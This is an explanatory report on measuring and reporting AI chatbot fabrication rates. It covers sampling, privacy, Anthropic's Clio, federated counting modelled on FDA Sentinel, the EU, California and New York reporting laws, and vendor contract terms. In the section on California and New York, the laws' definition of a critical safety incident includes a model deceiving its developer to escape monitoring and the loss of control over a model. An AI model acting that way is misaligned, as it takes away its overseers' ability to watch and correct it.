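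Deleting old conversations makes later investigations harder. If a pharmacist reports an invented dose after two months, the operator can no longer search all the old answers for similar ones, and the 1% sample would contain only about 3 of every 300 such answers. But the short fields take little space, so the operator could keep them longer than the text and use them to find and warn everyone who had asked version B about medicines. A report button should save the conversation at once so that it isn't deleted on schedule.

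### Why companies hold data back

Privacy is the most serious objection to an audit. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and removing names may not hide who they are. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details of activity in an incident report could help an outsider identify a user. They add that logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and that its promises to business customers may also forbid sharing. But an audit needs only a few thousand conversations, so privacy is a better argument for small samples and strict access than for no audit.

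Some business customers forbid the vendor or operator to keep any text. A law firm, for example, may have a duty to protect its clients' secrets. Suppose these customers receive 3 million of the invented service's 10 million monthly answers, and those answers contain 16,000 of the 30,000 fabrications. The other 7 million answers contain 14,000 fabrications, a rate of 0.2%. An audit of 32,000 of the answers that can be kept would typically give an interval of 0.15% to 0.26%, which excludes the true overall rate of 0.3%. A larger audit of the same traffic would narrow the interval around 0.2% without moving it closer to 0.3%.

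The operator can ask the excluded customers to check a random sample of answers and return only the number checked and the number of fabrications. If they refuse, the operator should publish the 0.2% as the rate for 70% of traffic. Counts by topic would let it roughly adjust the rate, since the excluded customers may ask more legal questions, but it still would not know whether those questions were also harder.

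Individual opt-outs cause the same bias. OpenAI's replay study left out users who had not allowed the company to train on their data, although some of them might have agreed to a quality check. Operators could ask users for permission to train on their data and permission to check quality separately.

Vendors can justify withholding some information as trade secrets, but less than they might like. A model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are valuable to competitors, and its full reasoning could help them train a copy, but a version identifier or the date of an update reveals little. A vendor that keeps the reasoning secret can still run a grader on it and give the operator the result. Traffic counts are commercially sensitive, so a vendor may prefer to show them only to an auditor bound by confidentiality.

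Participants in NIST's workshops also mentioned the "significant costs" of thorough monitoring. Storage is probably a small part of these costs. If each record, including retrieved documents, takes 50 kilobytes, a month of the invented service's traffic fills 500 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Expert time is far more expensive, at about 840 hours for the audit that uses a grader to sort answers. Keeping old models running permanently would tie up expensive hardware, but a vendor could store them and load them for a few days when an operator needs a replay.

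Legal risk discourages operators from estimating and reporting fabrications. A document estimating 30,000 fabrications a month would help anyone suing the operator, and NIST's participants said companies have little incentive to report incidents. But not knowing the rate may not protect an operator either, since a tribunal held Air Canada liable for a policy its chatbot invented. Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk of reporting by keeping some reports confidential, as California and New York do for the most serious AI incidents.

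### Sharing results without sharing conversations

Anthropic introduced Clio in 2024 to study how people use Claude without staff reading their conversations. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then drops groups with too few users or conversations, and another model checks the descriptions for private information. Analysts might learn, for example, how many people ask about tenancy law, but not who they are.

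A tool like Clio could supply denominators. If the operator of the hypothetical service also ran a grader on each conversation, it could publish the share of conversations flagged in each large topic. Clio does not check facts itself, so a conversation containing an invented court case would appear as legal research. The minimum group size would also hide rare problems. If it were 100 users, a group of 50 who had received the same invented dose would never appear. Clio's developers, whom Rao and colleagues quote, call this a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". The developers also warn that patterns found with Clio may not apply to other AI systems, so an operator can't substitute Anthropic's results for its own.

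Auditors can also work inside the vendor's systems, where they draw a sample, check the answers, and leave with counts and a few examples that contain no private details. This protects users better than sending copies of conversations to an outside office, but it lets the vendor influence the result. To limit this, the auditors should draw the sample themselves and compare the number of answers on the list they sample from with billing records, which would reveal missing traffic. They should also apply their own case definition and have the right to publish an unfavourable rate. The vendor can reasonably check the text for secrets before publication, provided it cannot change the numbers.

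The third approach comes from drug safety. In the FDA's Sentinel system, insurers and healthcare organisations keep their patient records on their own computers but store them in a common format. The system's coordinating centre writes a program to answer a question, such as how many people had a stroke soon after starting a particular drug. Each organisation runs the program on its own records and normally sends back only summary results, which the centre combines.

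Suppose a regulator asked ten operators of similar size, all using the same model, to have experts check 800 random answers each. An operator that found 2 fabrications could say only that its fabrication rate was between 0.03% and 0.90%. If all ten together found 24 in 8,000 answers, the interval for their combined traffic would be 0.19% to 0.45%. Each operator would send the regulator only the number of answers checked and the number of fabrications found, without sharing any conversations.

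Copying Sentinel would be harder than this example suggests, because insurance records already list diagnoses such as stroke, while somebody would have to check the AI's answers to find the fabrications in a log. All ten operators would have to use the same definition of a fabrication, and the regulator could test this by sending each of them the same set of answers with known fabrications. Health agencies also often suppress small counts to protect patients. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, does not let researchers publish counts from 1 to 10, and a similar rule would hide nearly all the results for individual operators. The regulator could reasonably accept small totals and suppress only the breakdowns, such as fabrications about one rare disease at one hospital.

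### What the law requires

Few reporting duties cover ordinary fabrications. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains the main EU duty. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes California's law. New York's law is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Older US rules for medical devices apply to some AI products.

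| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and some other cases |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days |
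| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful models | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours |
| US medical-device reporting | Device manufacturers | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | Usually 30 days |

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it after release according to a written plan (Article 72) and to report serious incidents (Article 73). A provider is roughly whoever puts the system on the market under its own name, so an operator that rents a model can be a provider. High-risk uses include hiring, education, essential services and the administration of justice. A general assistant that helps people write letters and plan holidays would normally not be high-risk. A legal research tool might be high-risk when sold to courts but not when sold to law firms.

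The EU has postponed these duties in practice. Incident reporting starts on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed above and on August 2, 2028 for AI in certain products that already have their own EU rules, according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, not Article 73 itself, but Article 73 covers no systems until those rules apply. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers blamed the delay on late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities, which had made compliance harder than expected.

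According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a high-risk system in the first group that is already on the market before December 2027 will have to comply only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. A new model version could therefore trigger the requirements if it counts as a substantial modification. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

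Even in a high-risk system, a fabrication alone would not require a report. The Commission's draft treats a "significant drop in accuracy" or unexpected behaviour as a possible malfunction, but the provider has to report it only if it leads to one of the listed harms. Indirect harm counts, so the provider must report an incident in which an AI system misreads a scan, a doctor relies on that reading and the patient is injured. An invented dose might also qualify if it injured a patient, but it would not if a pharmacist caught it.

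The draft also requires a provider to inform the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could make the cause harder to establish. The Commission's examples include software updates, configuration changes and edited logs. Before trying an older model, a provider should save the logs and a copy of the current setup, and replay conversations on that copy. Latvijas Banka still lists the guidance as a draft, so the details may change.

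The EU also entitles some operators to information and help from their vendors. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. This could include version records and test access. A separate provision lets companies that turn another provider's AI system into a high-risk one ask that provider for the system's known failure modes. They can't do so if the provider clearly ruled out such use, which a vendor can easily do in its terms.

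When one company supplies both the model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office will usually supervise instead of a national authority. It can demand information and conduct inspections, remotely or on site. The amendment also requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by September 2, 2027. Providers' results would be much easier to compare if the template had fields for a sample size, a case definition and an interval.

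**California and New York.** California's law has been in force since January 2026, and CIO Dive reports that New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both define a critical safety incident in almost the same words: harm from a "catastrophic risk"; injury or death caused by theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model; or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

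An ordinary fabrication fits none of these, even if it does great harm. A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control. If a model invented a dose that injured 60 patients, the developer would probably not have to report it under either law.

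Both laws require developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. The report must include the model's intended uses and a way to contact the company. Developers do not have to publish a fabrication rate or announce small updates. New York lets them redact trade secrets, but they must generally describe and justify each redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years. After opponents objected, California's legislators dropped a plan to require independent audits from 2030.

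**Medical devices.** US device rules come closest to covering fabrications that haven't hurt anyone, because manufacturers must report some malfunctions even when no one is injured. If an AI device invented a dangerous dose and a nurse caught it, the manufacturer might still have to report it. But the rules cover only products that the FDA regulates as devices, which excludes most general chatbots. They also depend on somebody noticing the malfunction.

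The FDA is looking for better ways to monitor such devices. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that the agency has given a contract to ECRI, a healthcare safety nonprofit. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said on November 18 that it would help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use and was looking for US hospitals to take part. He did not give the contract's value, a timetable or the names of any hospitals, and it is too early to tell whether the work will cover text-writing systems or measure fabrication.

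ECRI has also extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI and has begun receiving reports. These reports could reveal new kinds of failure, while the work for the FDA could show how devices perform over time. Schabacker also told buyers to ask who has authority to take a device offline and how they will check that human reviewers catch errors. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, says the UK, the EU and the US all shifted more of their oversight of medical AI to its real-world use during 2026. He expects patients to benefit only if regulators enforce the monitoring and somebody pays for it.

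### Contract terms to ask for now

The law gives most operators no right to this data, so they have to negotiate for it. The operator of the invented service could ask its vendor for these terms.

| Term | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Fixed versions | A model name that never changes its meaning, and an identifier for the serving software with every answer |
| Notice of changes | 30 days before any planned change that could affect answers, and one day after an emergency change |
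| Overlap | At least 90 days when the old and new versions are both available |
| Reruns | Access to a retired version on request for a year, for saved conversations |
| Notice of faults | The times and answer identifiers affected by any confirmed fault |
| Grader results | The number of fabrications and sound answers tested, the errors on each, and the case definition |
| Freedom to audit | Permission to keep logs, show samples to an outside auditor under confidentiality, and publish the resulting rates |

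The 90 days give the operator time to compare the old and new versions properly. At 2,000 expert checks a week for each version, detecting a doubled fabrication rate takes about four weeks. The operator then needs time to investigate, and to return to the old version if the new one is worse.

Some of these terms were already standard in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both let businesses choose dated versions of their models. Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It later promised to preserve these models' weights for as long as the company exists, but did not promise to let customers run them. To look for abuse, OpenAI normally kept the text that businesses sent through its API for up to 30 days, though approved customers could have it keep none. Vendors revise their terms often, so an operator should check the current ones before signing. It should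 also keep its own logs, since the vendor may delete its copy before a user reports a problem.

In return, the operator can send the vendor confirmed fabrications with their answer identifiers. This gives the vendor carefully checked examples from real use that it might never have found. The operator also needs its own customers either to let it keep a small random sample of their conversations or to agree to check a sample themselves and send back the counts.

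A small operator may not be able to negotiate these terms alone, but hospitals or law firms that use the same model could ask for them together. If they can get only two, they should choose fixed versions and a long overlap, because they can collect most of the other data themselves but cannot rerun a model that the vendor has withdrawn.
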